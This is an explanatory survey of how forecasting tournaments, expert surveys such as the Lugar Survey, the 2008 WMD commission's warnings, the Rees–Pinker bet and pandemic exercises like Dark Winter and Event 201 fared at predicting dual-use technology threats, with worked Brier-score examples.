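# Forecasting new dual-use technology threats: the record of tournaments, horizon scans and scenario exercises

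## Dual-use threats, foresight methods and how forecasts are scored

Dual-use technology is technology or knowledge that has beneficial uses but can also be used to cause harm. For example, DNA synthesis, the manufacture of genetic material to order, speeds up vaccine research but could also let someone rebuild a dangerous virus without a sample. Similarly, software that searches programs for security flaws helps companies repair their own products, but criminals can use it to find a way in. Governments, laboratories and researchers try to foresee such harms through expert panels, role-played crises, forecasting contests with published scores and other methods.

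It is hard to establish how well those methods work, partly because a new threat has no past record. For familiar dangers, analysts can start from a base rate, meaning how often events of the same kind have happened. *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019) puts the yearly risk of dying in a terrorist attack in the United States at 1 in 3.5 million, based on data from 1970 to 2007. Nobody can calculate such a figure for a cyberattack that leaves the whole country defenceless, because there has never been one. John Stuart Mill and John Maynard Keynes both doubted that one-off events can have probabilities. The usual reply is that every event is unique if described closely enough, and that a probability can still express how strongly someone believes something on the evidence they have.

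Warnings can also change the outcomes they predict. Suppose a panel reports that DNA suppliers don't screen their orders, the suppliers start screening, and no attack follows. Ten years later, an outsider cannot easily tell whether the panel exaggerated the threat or helped prevent an attack.

### Four methods and what they produce

Horizon scans, scenario exercises, expert surveys and forecasting tournaments produce different kinds of results, so they can't always be judged fairly by the same test.

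A horizon scan is a structured search, usually by an expert panel, for developments that are little noticed now but may matter later. *Safeguarding the Bioeconomy* (2020), a report by the National Academies, the main scientific advisory body in the United States, compared scanning procedures and found that most follow similar steps. Organisers set the scope and recruit participants from a wide range of backgrounds, who each write short entries on developments they have spotted. British government guidance suggests one entry per person per week, of no more than a page, describing the development, its relevance to the policy in question and why the writer thinks it important. Some scans stop there, while in others the panel meets to debate the entries and rate them for credibility, novelty, likelihood, impact and the time left to prepare. The result is a list, such as the 15 topics from a 2018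 international scan that could strongly affect biodiversity and that few conservationists had yet noticed.

The committee's expert advisers thought it wrong to judge such a list by its hit rate, since an event may never happen if someone spots the signal early and acts on it. They preferred to ask whether the scan led policy makers to consider more issues or options. The reasoning is sound, but almost any scan would pass that test. Checking for omissions is a harder test. If something major happened within the scan's scope and period and no entry mentions it, the panel missed it, and successful prevention can't explain the omission.

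In a scenario exercise, planners write or role-play stories of possible futures to test plans, not to state probabilities. They list the forces that shape the subject, separate the fairly certain outcomes from the uncertain ones, and combine the uncertain ones into stories. They then walk through a story, or act it out, to see where existing plans fail. Some also work backwards from a future they want to the decisions that could lead there. In one large exercise, the US National Intelligence Council spent two years consulting more than 2,500 people in over 35 countries for its 2017 *Global Trends* report, and had teams of experts play major international actors.

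A scenario exercise succeeds if it exposes a weakness that somebody then repairs, or at least one that a later crisis shows to have been real. Counting the details that came true is a poor test of either success or failure. Each added detail makes the whole scenario less probable, so even a good one will nearly always get its details wrong, and a lucky match of names or dates is little evidence of good planning.

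Expert elicitation is a structured procedure for getting probabilities or other judgments from specialists. The simplest form is a questionnaire sent once. The Delphi method, which can take several weeks, repeats the survey anonymously over several rounds and shows participants the group's earlier answers each time, so that they can revise their own without deferring to whoever is most senior or most talkative. Elicitation produces a set of judgments, often with a measure of how much the experts disagree. Researchers can eventually check probabilities with dates attached against what happened, but for rankings or opinions they can only observe whether the experts agree, which doesn't show that the experts are right.

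The National Academies committee also heard that experts' skill declines sharply outside their own narrow field, and that age, publications and years of experience don't explain who estimates unknown quantities well. Judgment is better in occupations with rapid feedback, such as weather forecasting and intensive care, but specialists in biological attack get hardly any such feedback.

A forecasting tournament is a contest in which people give probabilities for the answers to questions about the future. The organisers write each question with a deadline and a rule for deciding the answer, and entrants may change their probabilities as news comes in. When the outcome is known, the question "resolves" and the organisers score every forecast on it. They can then rank the entrants and combine their probabilities into a group forecast. The method is attractive because it judges forecasts by their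 accuracy, but it can only score questions that resolve while someone is still keeping records.

### Scoring a probability

Forecasts need numerical probabilities to be scored, because verbal ones are too vague. Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Forecasting Tournaments*, point out that "might happen" can mean a probability as low as 0.1 or as high as 0.9, depending on context, so a forecaster who uses the phrase is hardly ever wrong. Vague wording can also mislead the reader of a warning. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, the US joint chiefs of staff put the chance of success at roughly 30% and told President Kennedy that the plan had "a fair chance". The officer who wrote the report meant "not too good", but Kennedy apparently thought the odds were better than that.

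Numerical forecasts can be checked for calibration, meaning how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events happen. In a well-calibrated set of forecasts, events given a 10% chance happen about one time in ten. Calibration is a property of the whole set, so a single forecast of 10% is not wrong just because the event occurs.

The standard measure for individual forecasts is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better.

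| Stated probability | Score if the event happens | Score if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81 | (0.1 − 0)² = 0.01 |
| 50% | (0.5 − 1)² = 0.25 | (0.5 − 0)² = 0.25 |
| 90% | (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 | (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 |

Squaring punishes confident mistakes, so one miss at 90% adds as much to a forecaster's total as 81 hits at 90%. It also rewards forecasters for reporting what they believe. Someone who thinks an event is 70% likely expects an average score of 0.21 if they say so, and a worse 0.25 if they say 90% to look bolder. Some researchers add up the squared errors for both outcomes, "it happens" and "it does not", which doubles every figure in the table and makes the worst possible score 2. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) uses this version, so a 90% forecast scores 0.02 if the event happens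 and 1.62 if it does not. Brier scores from two publications are therefore comparable only once the reader has checked which formula each one uses.

Good calibration is not enough to make a forecaster useful. In *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition*, Moore, Swift and colleagues (2017) give the example of a city where it rains on half of all days and a forecaster who announces a 50% chance of rain every morning. That forecaster is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide which day to hold a picnic. A second forecaster could say 90% on half the days and 10% on the rest, and also be calibrated. On the Brier score, where lower is better, the first forecaster averages 0.25 and the second 0.09. The second can tell likely events from unlikely ones, a skill that statisticians call discrimination or resolution.

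The Brier score equals the calibration error, minus the discrimination, plus a term for how variable the events are. In the rainy city that last term is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 and both forecasters have zero calibration error. The rival's advantage of 0.16 comes entirely from discrimination, which is (0.9 − 0.5)² = 0.16 on the wet-looking days and (0.1 − 0.5)² = 0.16 on the others. Separating calibration from discrimination matters for rare threats, because a forecaster who puts 1% on every conceivable disaster may be well calibrated and still give no guidance on which one to prepare for.

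### The IARPA contest and the Good Judgment Project

Modern forecasting tournaments grew out of a 2005 study by Philip Tetlock, which covered about 29,000 predictions by 284 experts on political and economic affairs. The experts often failed to beat simple statistical models. According to Moore and colleagues, they were on average 12 percentage points too confident. The gap was more than 20 points on long-range questions in their own field and about 3 points on short-range questions outside it. Most warnings about new technology are long-range judgments by specialists on their own subject, so they belong to the most overconfident group. The study was limited because Tetlock had promised the experts anonymity and they gained nothing by being accurate.

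In 2011 the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), the research arm of the US intelligence community, began four years of forecasting tournaments, with more than 500 questions on topics such as oil prices, changes of leadership and clashes in the East China Sea. Five university-based teams recruited their own forecasters and submitted combined probabilities every day. The Good Judgment Project, which Tetlock and Mellers ran from the University of Pennsylvania, led by so much after two years that IARPA stopped funding the other four teams.

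The project was both a tournament entry and an experiment. It recruited volunteer forecasters with at least a bachelor's degree through professional societies, alumni associations and science blogs. In the first year, the researchers randomly assigned them to different training and ways of working. Forecasters received either no training, a 45-minute module on imagining alternative futures, or one of the same length on probability, which taught them to look for base rates and average several estimates. They worked alone, alone but with sight of the crowd's forecasts, in online teams, or in a prediction market, where people trade contracts whose value depends on the event.

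Mellers and colleagues found that both kinds of training helped and that the probability module helped more. Team members forecast more accurately than people who could only see the crowd's forecasts, who in turn did better than those working alone. Because participants were randomly assigned to these conditions, the differences are good evidence that the training and the teamwork caused the improvement.

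At the end of that year the researchers put the best 60 forecasters, the top 2%, in five teams of 12. These were the first superforecasters, a term now used for people, usually generalists, selected for top accuracy in earlier tournaments. They did better than untrained people working alone in the second year, though sceptics had expected their luck to run out. On the scale that runs to 2, they scored 0.25 in the first week of a question's life, against 0.46 for the untrained people, and 0.07 against 0.26 in the final week. Hard work was part of the reason, as superforecasters made an average of 7.8 predictions per question and people working alone made 1.4.

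The project's best formula for combining forecasts gave more weight to people with good records and less to old forecasts, and pushed the group's answer closer to 0 or 1. Of its daily forecasts, 86.2% were on the right side of 50/50, and Tetlock and colleagues report that it beat the plain average of untrained people working alone by 60%. The 86.2% figure makes the formula look slightly better than it was, because it includes the days just before a question closed, when the answer was often fairly plain.

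Moore and colleagues studied calibration in 494,552 forecasts by 2,860 people, excluding superforecasters. They summarise the overconfidence as about 3%. On average, people were 65.4% sure of the outcome they thought most likely and were right 63.3% of the time. Training and teamwork together cut the gap to about 1 point, close to the record of weather forecasters, who are traditionally held up as models of good calibration. Calibration was weak at the top of the scale, where forecasts made with complete certainty came true only 84% of the time. Giving a catastrophe a probability near zero is the same kind of forecast, because it expresses near-certainty that the catastrophe will not happen.

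The questions limit how far these results generalize. They were mostly geopolitical, stayed open for 114 days on average, and generally resolved within a year. IARPA also excluded events it considered less than 10% or more than 90% likely, so the contest hardly tested the very small probabilities that matter most for unprecedented threats. Such small probabilities also pose their own statistical problems.

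Even within these limits, events surprised good forecasters. One question asked in September 2011 whether a confrontation involving government forces in the South or East China Sea would kill a civilian by the end of the year. The best forecasters started near the base rate of 20% and lowered their estimates as quiet weeks passed. On 11 December a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. The trained teams scored 1.44 on that question, worse than the 1.31 of untrained people working alone. Their reasoning may still have been good, since one question is not enough to judge it.

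One widely repeated claim about the project goes beyond its evidence. In their 2019 chapter, Mellers and colleagues wrote that the project's methods made lay forecasters 30% more accurate than professional intelligence analysts, some of whom had classified information. The underlying comparison was between the project's best formula and a prediction market inside the intelligence agencies. On 139 questions from 2013 and 2014, the formula was 34.7% more accurate. Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, of Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the project, acknowledge that no data directly compare superforecasters with analysts.

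*Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (technicalities, Misha_Yagudin and Arb, 2022), a review for the consultancy Arb, attributes part of the gap to the formula. The project's own prediction market did about as well as the analysts' market, and the simple average of its forecasters did notably worse. The reviewers found only one study that compared a crowd of forecasters with a crowd of domain experts (specialists in the field a question is about), and the forecasters won by about 3%. The contest therefore shows convincingly that some people forecast better than others and that practice in probability helps, but it does not settle whether a generalist or a virologist would better forecast questions about a virus.

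### Capability questions and event questions

Forecasts about dangerous technology are of two kinds that are easy to confuse. Capability questions are about what a technology will be able to do, such as whether an AI system will reach a given score on a given test by a given date. Event questions are about whether a harmful event will happen in the world. *US Intelligence Agencies Want to Crowdsource the Future*, a Discover article about the launch of the IARPA contest, included among its sample questions an event question of the sort that interests biosecurity planners: how likely was the World Health Organization to declare a flu pandemic in 2011?

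Capability questions can resolve often and soon, so forecasters build up a record on them quickly. Questions about catastrophe mostly resolve "no", so a forecaster who always says 1% gets excellent scores until the event occurs. A capability also leads to harm only if somebody gets access to the technology, wants to hurt people with it, carries out the plan competently and gets past the defences, so a forecaster can be right about the technology and badly wrong about the damage.

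A conditional forecast, which gives the probability of one event assuming another has happened, can spell out one of these links. It can also express a warning in a way that accounts for the response, with one probability if the government acts and another if it does not. IARPA used the format in 72 of the 344 questions that Moore and colleagues analysed. One was whether North Korea would carry out another successful nuclear detonation before March 2014, first if a United Nations sanctions committee added names to its list, then if it did not. Forecasters answered both halves, but only one could be scored, because the committee would either add names or not. A government that acts on a warning therefore never finds out how good the forecast for not acting was.

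## Expert warnings of mass-casualty terrorism, 2005 to 2020

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many security specialists expected terrorists to turn to nuclear, biological, chemical or radiological weapons. Most gave no probability or deadline, so nobody can score their forecasts. A US senator's survey, a congressional commission and a bet between two professors are exceptions, and their deadlines have now passed.

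### The Lugar Survey

In late 2004 and early 2005, Senator Richard Lugar sent a questionnaire to 132 specialists in proliferation and national security, and 85 returned it. Lugar, an Indiana Republican, chaired the Senate Foreign Relations Committee and had co-written the 1991 law under which the United States paid to secure and dismantle Soviet weapons. The respondents included two former defence secretaries, a former CIA director, a former head of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory and the disarmament campaigner Joseph Rotblat. Lugar left out officials then serving in the administration, recruited from both left and right, and promised to print the respondents' names without attributing their answers. He cautioned in *The Lugar Survey on Proliferation Threats and Responses* (Lugar, 2005) that this was not a scientific poll of the whole national security community.

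The nuclear question was about the probability of "an attack involving a nuclear explosion occurring somewhere in the world", so an attack by a government would count. The biological question was about "a major biological terrorist attack that inflicts numerous fatalities", and the chemical question was worded almost identically. The radiological question was about a dirty bomb (an explosive that scatters radioactive material) that "affects a major portion of a city". Respondents answered each question for the next five years and for the next ten.

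| Attack | Median, 5 years | Median, 10 years | Average, 10 years | Did it happen by 2015? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | 10% | 20% | 29.2% | No |
| Biological | 10% | 20% | 32.6% | No |
| Chemical | 15% | 15% | 30.5% | Not on a strict reading |
| Radiological | 25% | 40% | 39.8% | No |

Three of the ten-year averages are well above the medians because a minority gave very high answers. Four people, for example, were certain of a nuclear attack within ten years. The median for a chemical attack is 15% over both five and ten years, which is odd because it would mean that all the risk fell in the first five years.

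The chemical question is the hardest to settle. In 2006 and 2007 insurgents in Iraq loaded chlorine onto truck bombs, and one in Ramadi in April 2007 killed more than 20 people, but the explosives caused most of the deaths in these attacks. In August 2013 rockets filled with the nerve agent sarin killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, outside Damascus. The United States and its allies blamed the Syrian government, which would make it a state attack. Islamic State was plainly a terrorist group, but the mustard agent it fired at the Syrian town of Marea in August 2015 killed very few people. The strict answer is therefore no, although someone who counted every death in the chlorine bombings, or called Ghouta terrorism, would say yes. *Constructing an Elicitation on the Risks of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (Booker, Baxter and Scouras, 2024), a reanalysis for the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics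 Laboratory, counts no attack of any of the four kinds since 2005. It also lists "terrorist" among the words the survey should have defined.

Lugar's respondents did worst when asked how many countries would newly acquire nuclear weapons, a question with a much clearer answer. The median replies were two within five years, four within ten and six within twenty, and one respondent expected 50 within twenty. North Korea tested its first device in 2006, and no other country has acquired nuclear weapons since. The five-year forecast was roughly right, but only 8 of 77 people answered below two for the ten-year period, and only 3 of 63 for the twenty-year period. Nine countries had built nuclear weapons in the sixty years to 2005, a base rate of about three every twenty years, which is half the median twenty-year forecast.

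### Scoring a quiet decade

The attack forecasts are harder to fault. If the four ten-year medians were exactly right and the four risks were independent, the chance of a decade without any attack was 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.85 × 0.6, or about 33%. Someone who initially gave equal odds to the panel's figures and to the view that all four risks were close to zero should, after ten years without an attack, still give the panel's figures a chance of about 25%. The evidence against the panel's averages is slightly stronger, because they imply only a 20% chance of a decade without an attack.

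Lugar acknowledged that the risks were not independent. A group with the money, scientists and safe haven to build one of these weapons would be better placed to build another, and a single police raid could end several projects at once. If the risks rise and fall together, attacks are concentrated in fewer decades and more decades pass with none. If the other attacks happened only in decades that also saw a dirty bomb, the chance of a decade without any attack would be 60%, the same as the chance of no dirty bomb. If each kind of attack ruled out the others, the chance would fall to 5%, but it is hard to see why that would be so. The true figure under the panel's medians was therefore probably above the 33% for independent risks, which makes the decade without attacks even weaker evidence against those medians.

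The survey's most quoted figure is Lugar's estimate that the combined risk of some attack with a weapon of mass destruction was up to 50% over five years and "as much as 70%" over ten. He also noted that compounding the separate answers was not a proper way to calculate this risk. Booker and colleagues could not work out where the two numbers came from. Compounding the medians as if the risks were independent gives 48% and 67%, so Lugar's staff may have done the calculation that the report warned against.

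Lower Brier scores are better, and a constant 50% forecast earns 0.25. If none of the four events happened, the experts' median ten-year forecasts score 0.066 on average, their mean forecasts score 0.111, and a sceptic who said 1% every time scores 0.0001. The sceptic's lead depends heavily on the chemical question. If Ghouta counts as terrorism, the medians score 0.241, narrowly beating the sceptic's 0.245. When one common cause can decide all four outcomes, four good scores may amount to little more than one success.

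The group averages also overstate how accurate the individual respondents were. Scouras, in *Framing the Questions*, puts the standard deviation of the ten-year nuclear answers at about 26 percentage points. The respondents' Brier scores on that question therefore averaged about 0.15, compared with 0.085 for the group's average answer.

A longer period without attacks is better evidence of how well the experts predicted. Booker and colleagues calculated how likely four quiet five-year periods in a row would be for different estimates of the risk. If the risk of one kind of attack were 15% per period, the chance of such a run would be about half, compared with 4% if the risk were 55%. Combining all four five-year medians gives a 7% chance of twenty years without any attack, assuming that the respondents expected the risk to stay level. Booker and colleagues conclude that the experts predicted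 poorly. That conclusion is fair for respondents who answered 50% or more, but the first ten years alone do not establish it for the median respondent.

### The survey's flaws and its later use

The reanalysis's stronger criticisms are of how Lugar collected the answers. He and his staff chose "elites" they knew, so the results cannot represent the whole field. No single person could be an expert in smuggled uranium, nerve agents and microbiology, yet almost everyone answered almost every question. Lugar did not ask respondents for their reasoning or for a range around each estimate, and he published charts but not the individual answers.

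The replies to most of the attack questions ran from 0 to 100% or close to it. Booker and colleagues estimated 651 individual answers from the charts and found that the type of weapon and the length of the period together accounted for 8% of the variation. They also found an unusual cluster of answers in the middle of the scale. On the ten-year nuclear question, 16.5% of respondents gave an answer in the fifties, compared with 1.3% in the forties and 1.3% in the sixties. People often say "fifty-fifty" when they mean that they have no idea, and if some of these experts did so, the published averages mix real estimates with admissions of ignorance.

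Later writers mostly ignored these problems. Booker and colleagues found 119 documents that cited the survey between 2005 and mid-2023, and 105 of them used it without serious criticism. Of the 94 that quoted figures, 37 gave the median or average and only 14 mentioned how widely the answers varied. Lugar's staff had put the percentages first because they expected the press to want them, though they considered the written answers more informative.

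Some writers also changed what the figures referred to, as passages reprinted in the appendix by Baxter, Booker and Scouras (2024) show. One 2005 paper on terror warnings presents the 29.2% as the chance of a nuclear attack on the United States, though the question covered the whole world. The Bellona Foundation, an environmental group, ran a headline about a 70% chance of a nuclear terrorist act, though the 70% covered all four kinds of weapon. Despite this attention, Booker and colleagues found no official legislative or executive policy document that cited the survey, and little sign that it had changed anyone's mind.

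### The 2008 commission

Congress set up the nine-member Commission on the Prevention of WMD Proliferation and Terrorism in response to the inquiry into the September 11 attacks. Its report, *World at Risk* (2008), forecast that a terrorist attack with a weapon of mass destruction somewhere in the world by the end of 2013 was "more likely than not" unless the world "acts decisively and with great urgency". The commission confined the report to nuclear and biological weapons, and thought terrorists were more likely to obtain and use a biological one.

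The commissioners had interviewed more than 250 officials and experts over six months, but their report does not explain how the interviews led to a figure above 50%. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objected within days that the commissioners had made no attempt to justify the claim in over 100 pages. Arms Control Wonk's blog post *WMD Terrorism Commission Report* (2008) compared the report unfavourably with the 22-page Gilpatric Report of 1965, which at least "made an argument". According to the Arms Control Association's *WMD Commission Issues Findings*, the forecast drew more attention and criticism than the 15 recommendations it was meant to support.

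All nine members signed the letters that accompanied the report, and in a follow-up the Commission on the Prevention of WMD Proliferation and Terrorism (2010) called the forecast a "unanimous threat assessment". This agreement is weak evidence, because experts outside the commission disagreed sharply. Scouras lists estimates of the risk of nuclear terrorism from the same years. William Perry, a former defence secretary, gave even odds of an attack within a decade, while the physicist David Albright gave less than 1%. In 2007 the physicist Richard Garwin put the risk to an American or European city at 10 to 20% a year. At that rate, the nineteen years since then would have had only a 1% to 14% chance of passing without an attack, as they have.

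One of the commissioners, the Harvard political scientist Graham Allison, had also answered Lugar's questionnaire. He wrote in 1995 that without determined action Americans should expect acts of nuclear terrorism before the end of the decade. In 2004 he judged a nuclear attack on America more likely than not in the next ten years. The Cato Institute pointed out that he repeated this forecast in 2006, still with a ten-year period.

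No terrorist mass-casualty attack with a biological or nuclear weapon took place by the end of 2013, but the forecast's wording makes it hard to mark as wrong. It set no minimum number of deaths, and in April 2013 somebody mailed letters containing ricin, a toxin covered by the Biological Weapons Convention, to President Obama and a senator. Nobody died, and few people would say the commission had such letters in mind. A bigger difficulty is that the forecast applied only if the world failed to act, so a defender can always reply that the world did act. The commission repeated the forecast unchanged in its progress report, *The Clock Is Ticking*, and again in 2010, which suggests its members didn't think the world had yet done enough.

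### What terrorists had managed

Earlier attacks gave reasons to doubt the warnings, at least about biological weapons. *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy of Bioterrorism* (Leitenberg 2009) counts four significant episodes, including these three. In 1984 the Rajneeshee cult spread salmonella in The Dalles, Oregon, in a failed attempt to influence a local election. Between 1990 and 1993 the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo tried to produce botulinum toxin and anthrax but never obtained a dangerous strain of either bacterium. Al-Qaeda began work on anthrax in Afghanistan in 1997 but had hardly got past the planning stage when allied troops overran the site in December 2001.

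In the fourth case, someone posted high-quality anthrax powder to several addresses in the United States in September and October 2001, infecting 22 people and killing five. The FBI announced in 2008 that the sender was Bruce Ivins, who had worked for 27 years at the US Army's infectious disease laboratory and died before he could stand trial. If the FBI was right, the only one of these attackers to make an effective weapon was a professional with legitimate access to dangerous strains and good equipment. That is a reason to worry about insiders, but most of the warnings concerned foreign terrorist groups. The commissioners themselves accepted intelligence estimates that terrorists' biological capabilities were "rudimentary".

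Aum Shinrikyo released sarin on the Tokyo subway in 1995 and killed more than a dozen people, though Leitenberg notes that this was a small fraction of the possible toll. Lugar's respondents therefore had a precedent for a deadly chemical attack by terrorists, but none for a terrorist nuclear explosion or a dirty bomb in a city. They still thought a dirty bomb was the most likely attack.

### The Rees–Pinker bet

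Martin Rees, Britain's Astronomer Royal, first warned about biological catastrophe in 2002. On Long Bets, a website where people bet on predictions for charity, he bet that "bioterror or bioerror" would cause a million casualties in one event, within a six-month period starting no later than the end of 2020. By "bioerror" he meant an accident with the same effect as an attack. According to the Long Now Foundation's *12 Long Bets and Predictions about 02020* (2020), the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker took the other side in 2017, for $400.

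*Martin Rees and Steven Pinker* (Rees 2021), a joint account by the two men, sets out their disagreement. Rees argued that rare extreme events dominate the risk, and that biotechnology was giving more people the means to cause one. Unlike a nuclear weapon, a dangerous pathogen does not require large and conspicuous equipment. Pinker agreed that catastrophes are not astronomically unlikely, but thought the odds were against any specific, extreme event that had never happened. He argued that few people want senseless destruction, and that only a small fraction of them have the knowledge and discipline to engineer a superbug.

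COVID-19 then killed far more than a million people. The bet excluded natural pandemics, so the result depended on whether the virus had escaped from a laboratory in Wuhan. When the bet came due in January 2021, most experts favoured an animal origin, but Rees and Pinker agreed the evidence was too uncertain and put off the decision. The science writer Matt Ridley, who believes the virus came from the laboratory, reported in December 2024 that they had later decided that Rees would win if two public health agencies from a list of 11 declared a laboratory origin more likely than not by the end of 2024. None had done so when Ridley wrote, and he expected Pinker to win.

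In *The inside story of my Covid bio bet*, Pinker (2024) explains that he and Rees borrowed the rule from Metaculus, a forecasting website, because their own wording was too vague to settle the bet. He had told Ridley that he put the chance of a laboratory leak at 0.6, so he was about to win a bet he thought he had probably lost on the facts. Rees also believed the odds had shifted towards a leak. The scientific evidence has not become more conclusive since. Twenty-three members of a World Health Organization advisory group, writing in Nature's *COVID's origins*, say that most peer-reviewed evidence supports an animal origin but leaves room for doubt. Pinker wins under the agreed rule, but mainly because health agencies have been silent, so the result is weak evidence of who judged the risk better.

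### Why the estimates ran high

Some critics blame incentives. Carl Bialik argued in the *Wall Street Journal* in 2005 that a greater risk makes arms experts more valuable, more prominent and easier to fund, and that politicians commission such surveys to raise awareness, which alarming results do best. Leitenberg reports that the US government authorised $57 billion for biological defence after the anthrax letters, and he expected that people who wanted the funding to continue would keep issuing warnings. In Lugar's survey, 79% of respondents said their country spent too little on non-proliferation and nobody said it spent too much, but people who sincerely feared an attack would say the same. Lugar also did not reveal individual answers, so respondents had little to gain personally by exaggerating.

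A second explanation, which doesn't require bad faith, is that people interested in proliferation were already inclined to worry about it. Michael Krepon, who had answered the survey, quoted the political scientist Richard Betts making this point when he looked back on it in Arms Control Wonk's *Experts Predict 2010 Will Be Terrible* (2009). If Betts was right, asking more specialists from the same field would only have repeated the bias.

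The missing base rate must have made the questions harder, but it cannot fully explain the errors, because the same experts overestimated the spread of nuclear weapons to new states, where they could have counted past cases. Vivid scenarios probably also played a part. Leitenberg describes a Department of Homeland Security official who proposed in 2008 to illustrate the current threat by modelling a biological attack on a city like Providence, Rhode Island. Such a model estimates how many people an attack would kill if it worked, not whether anyone could carry it out, and readers can easily confuse the two.

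Thinking through the attacker's difficulties makes a successful attack seem less likely. A terrorist group has to obtain a dangerous strain, grow it, turn it into a form that spreads, release it effectively and avoid arrest throughout. If it had an even chance at each of these five steps, it would succeed one time in 32. The real chances are unknown and may be much better for a skilled insider like the anthrax sender, but an expert who imagines only the release overlooks most of the steps at which a plot can fail.

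Defenders of the warnings reply that the warnings helped prevent attacks. By 2005 the programme that Lugar co-founded had helped to destroy 6,624 Soviet nuclear warheads, and the raid in Afghanistan had ended al-Qaeda's anthrax project. But both happened before the respondents gave their estimates, so the respondents should already have taken them into account. Lugar also asked how likely an attack was without assuming that governments would do nothing, so an expert who expected the warnings to work should have given a lower estimate. The commission did forecast what would happen if governments did nothing. It can therefore credit prevention for the years without an attack, but only because the absence of an attack could never have counted against its forecast.

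Successful prevention should also leave some evidence, such as foiled plots or captured laboratories. Leitenberg found no public sign that any international terrorist group had started to develop biological weapons between the raid of December 2001 and 2009, so there may have been little for the warnings to prevent. The argument that warnings prevented attacks is stronger for nuclear terrorism, because governments went on securing bomb material after 2005 and nobody can know which badly guarded store a thief would have tried. Leitenberg was more worried that the warnings might help to cause the attack that experts feared, because he thought years of them had explained to terrorists why biological weapons would be useful.

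## Pandemic exercises and disease forecasts before COVID-19

Some specialists who feared a biological attack asked senior officials to act out the response to one, then published lessons from what went wrong. Dark Winter, Clade X, Crimson Contagion and Event 201 became famous in 2020 because COVID-19 resembled parts of their scenarios. The organisers did not estimate how likely their scenarios were, so the exercises cannot be given Brier scores, but the problems they reported can be compared with those that appeared in 2020.

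### How a pandemic exercise works

Dark Winter, Clade X and Event 201 were tabletop exercises, in which participants play ministers or advisers and talk through their decisions. The organisers write the story beforehand and release it in stages through briefings, mock news reports and "injects". An inject is new information, such as a jump in cases or a state's request for ventilators, that forces a choice.

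The US Department of Health and Human Services ran Crimson Contagion as a functional exercise, in which staff do their normal jobs from their real operations centres in response to an imaginary emergency. According to the department's *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise After-Action Report* (2020), a control team in Washington oversaw play, and a second team stood in for the states, agencies and companies that were not taking part. Evaluators at each site recorded the players' decisions and compared them with the official plans.

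An after-action report then lists what worked, what failed and what to change. Several federal bodies that fund or oversee emergency preparedness require these reports, according to a paper for the National Academies. The recommendations still have to be funded and carried out.

### The four exercises

The Johns Hopkins University biodefence centre and three partner organisations ran Dark Winter at Andrews Air Force Base, near Washington, on 22 and 23 June 2001. The former senator Sam Nunn played the president, and the governor of Oklahoma played himself. In the scenario, terrorists set off a smallpox outbreak in American shopping malls (Pearce, 2019, *Pandemic simulation exercise spotlights massive preparedness gap*). The players had about 12 million doses of vaccine and ran short within two simulated weeks. The organisers concluded that senior officials did not understand what a biological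 attack would involve, that the country had too little vaccine and too few spare hospital beds, and that federal and state leaders would clash over who was in charge. The organisers had assumed that each patient would infect ten others, which is higher than most estimates from real smallpox outbreaks.

Clade X was a one-day tabletop exercise held in Washington on 15 May 2018. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2018) recruited former senior officials and a serving congresswoman to advise the president in mock meetings of the National Security Council. Indiana Public Media's *The Lessons Of A Pandemic Simulation* explains that a group that wanted to cut the world's population to pre-industrial levels had created the virus. The scenario covered twenty months, and the virus killed 150 million people. The center then asked the government to develop the ability to make new vaccines and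 drugs within months, strengthen the public health system and plan how to use all the country's hospitals in a catastrophe. It also called for an international strategy for research that makes pandemics more likely. Its director, Tom Inglesby, said in HeraldNet's *This mock pandemic killed 150 million people* that several administrations had left many of the hard issues unresolved.

Crimson Contagion was much larger. Its main part ran from 13 to 16 August 2019 and involved 19 federal departments and agencies, 12 states, 74 local health departments and regional coalitions, and 87 hospitals. In the scenario, tourists caught a new strain of H7N9 bird flu in China and carried it home, and doctors found the first American case in Chicago. Participants started 47 days after that case, with forecasts of 110 million illnesses and 586,000 deaths in the United States.

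HHS reported that it was formally responsible for leading the response but could not assign tasks to other departments and had no money to pay them. The country could not make enough vaccines, masks, needles or syringes, and other governments would be competing for the same imports. Players did not know whether the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct private industry, could help. States sent requests for supplies without a standard form and often received no acknowledgement. Some states did not know whether to ask HHS or the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which is part of HHS.

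The Johns Hopkins center organised Event 201 with the World Economic Forum and the Gates Foundation. It took place in New York on 18 October 2019, about ten weeks before China reported the outbreak in Wuhan. Fifteen leaders from business, government and public health formed a fictional "Pandemic Emergency Board". According to the background sheet by Adalja and Warmbrod (2019), in *CAPS*, the disease in the scenario was caused by a coronavirus of the same family as SARS and MERS, which had passed from bats to pigs. In the scenario, it spread from Brazilian pig farms to every country and killed 65 million people in 18 months. Diplomatic Courier's *A Global Health Crisis in Four Parts* lists the players' four problems as medical supplies, travel and trade, the economy, and communication with the public.

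### Their lessons and the events of 2020

| Subject | Finding or assumption | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Medical supplies | Crimson Contagion: masks and other supplies would run short, and imports would not fill the gap | Hospitals ran short of masks and gowns in spring 2020, and states bid against each other |
| Who leads | Crimson Contagion: participants were unsure whether HHS or the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) was in charge | HHS led at first, and FEMA took over coordination in March 2020 |
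| Emergency powers | Crimson Contagion: a nationwide emergency declaration under disaster law was unlikely | President Trump made one on 13 March 2020 |
| Money | Crimson Contagion: extra funds from Congress could take two months or more | Trump signed an $8.3 billion package 11 days after the White House asked for money |
| Schools | Crimson Contagion: districts would close at different times and cause confusion | Almost all closed in March 2020, but reopening dates varied widely |
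| Misinformation | Event 201: governments and companies needed better ways to fight it | False claims about the virus, treatments and vaccines spread widely |
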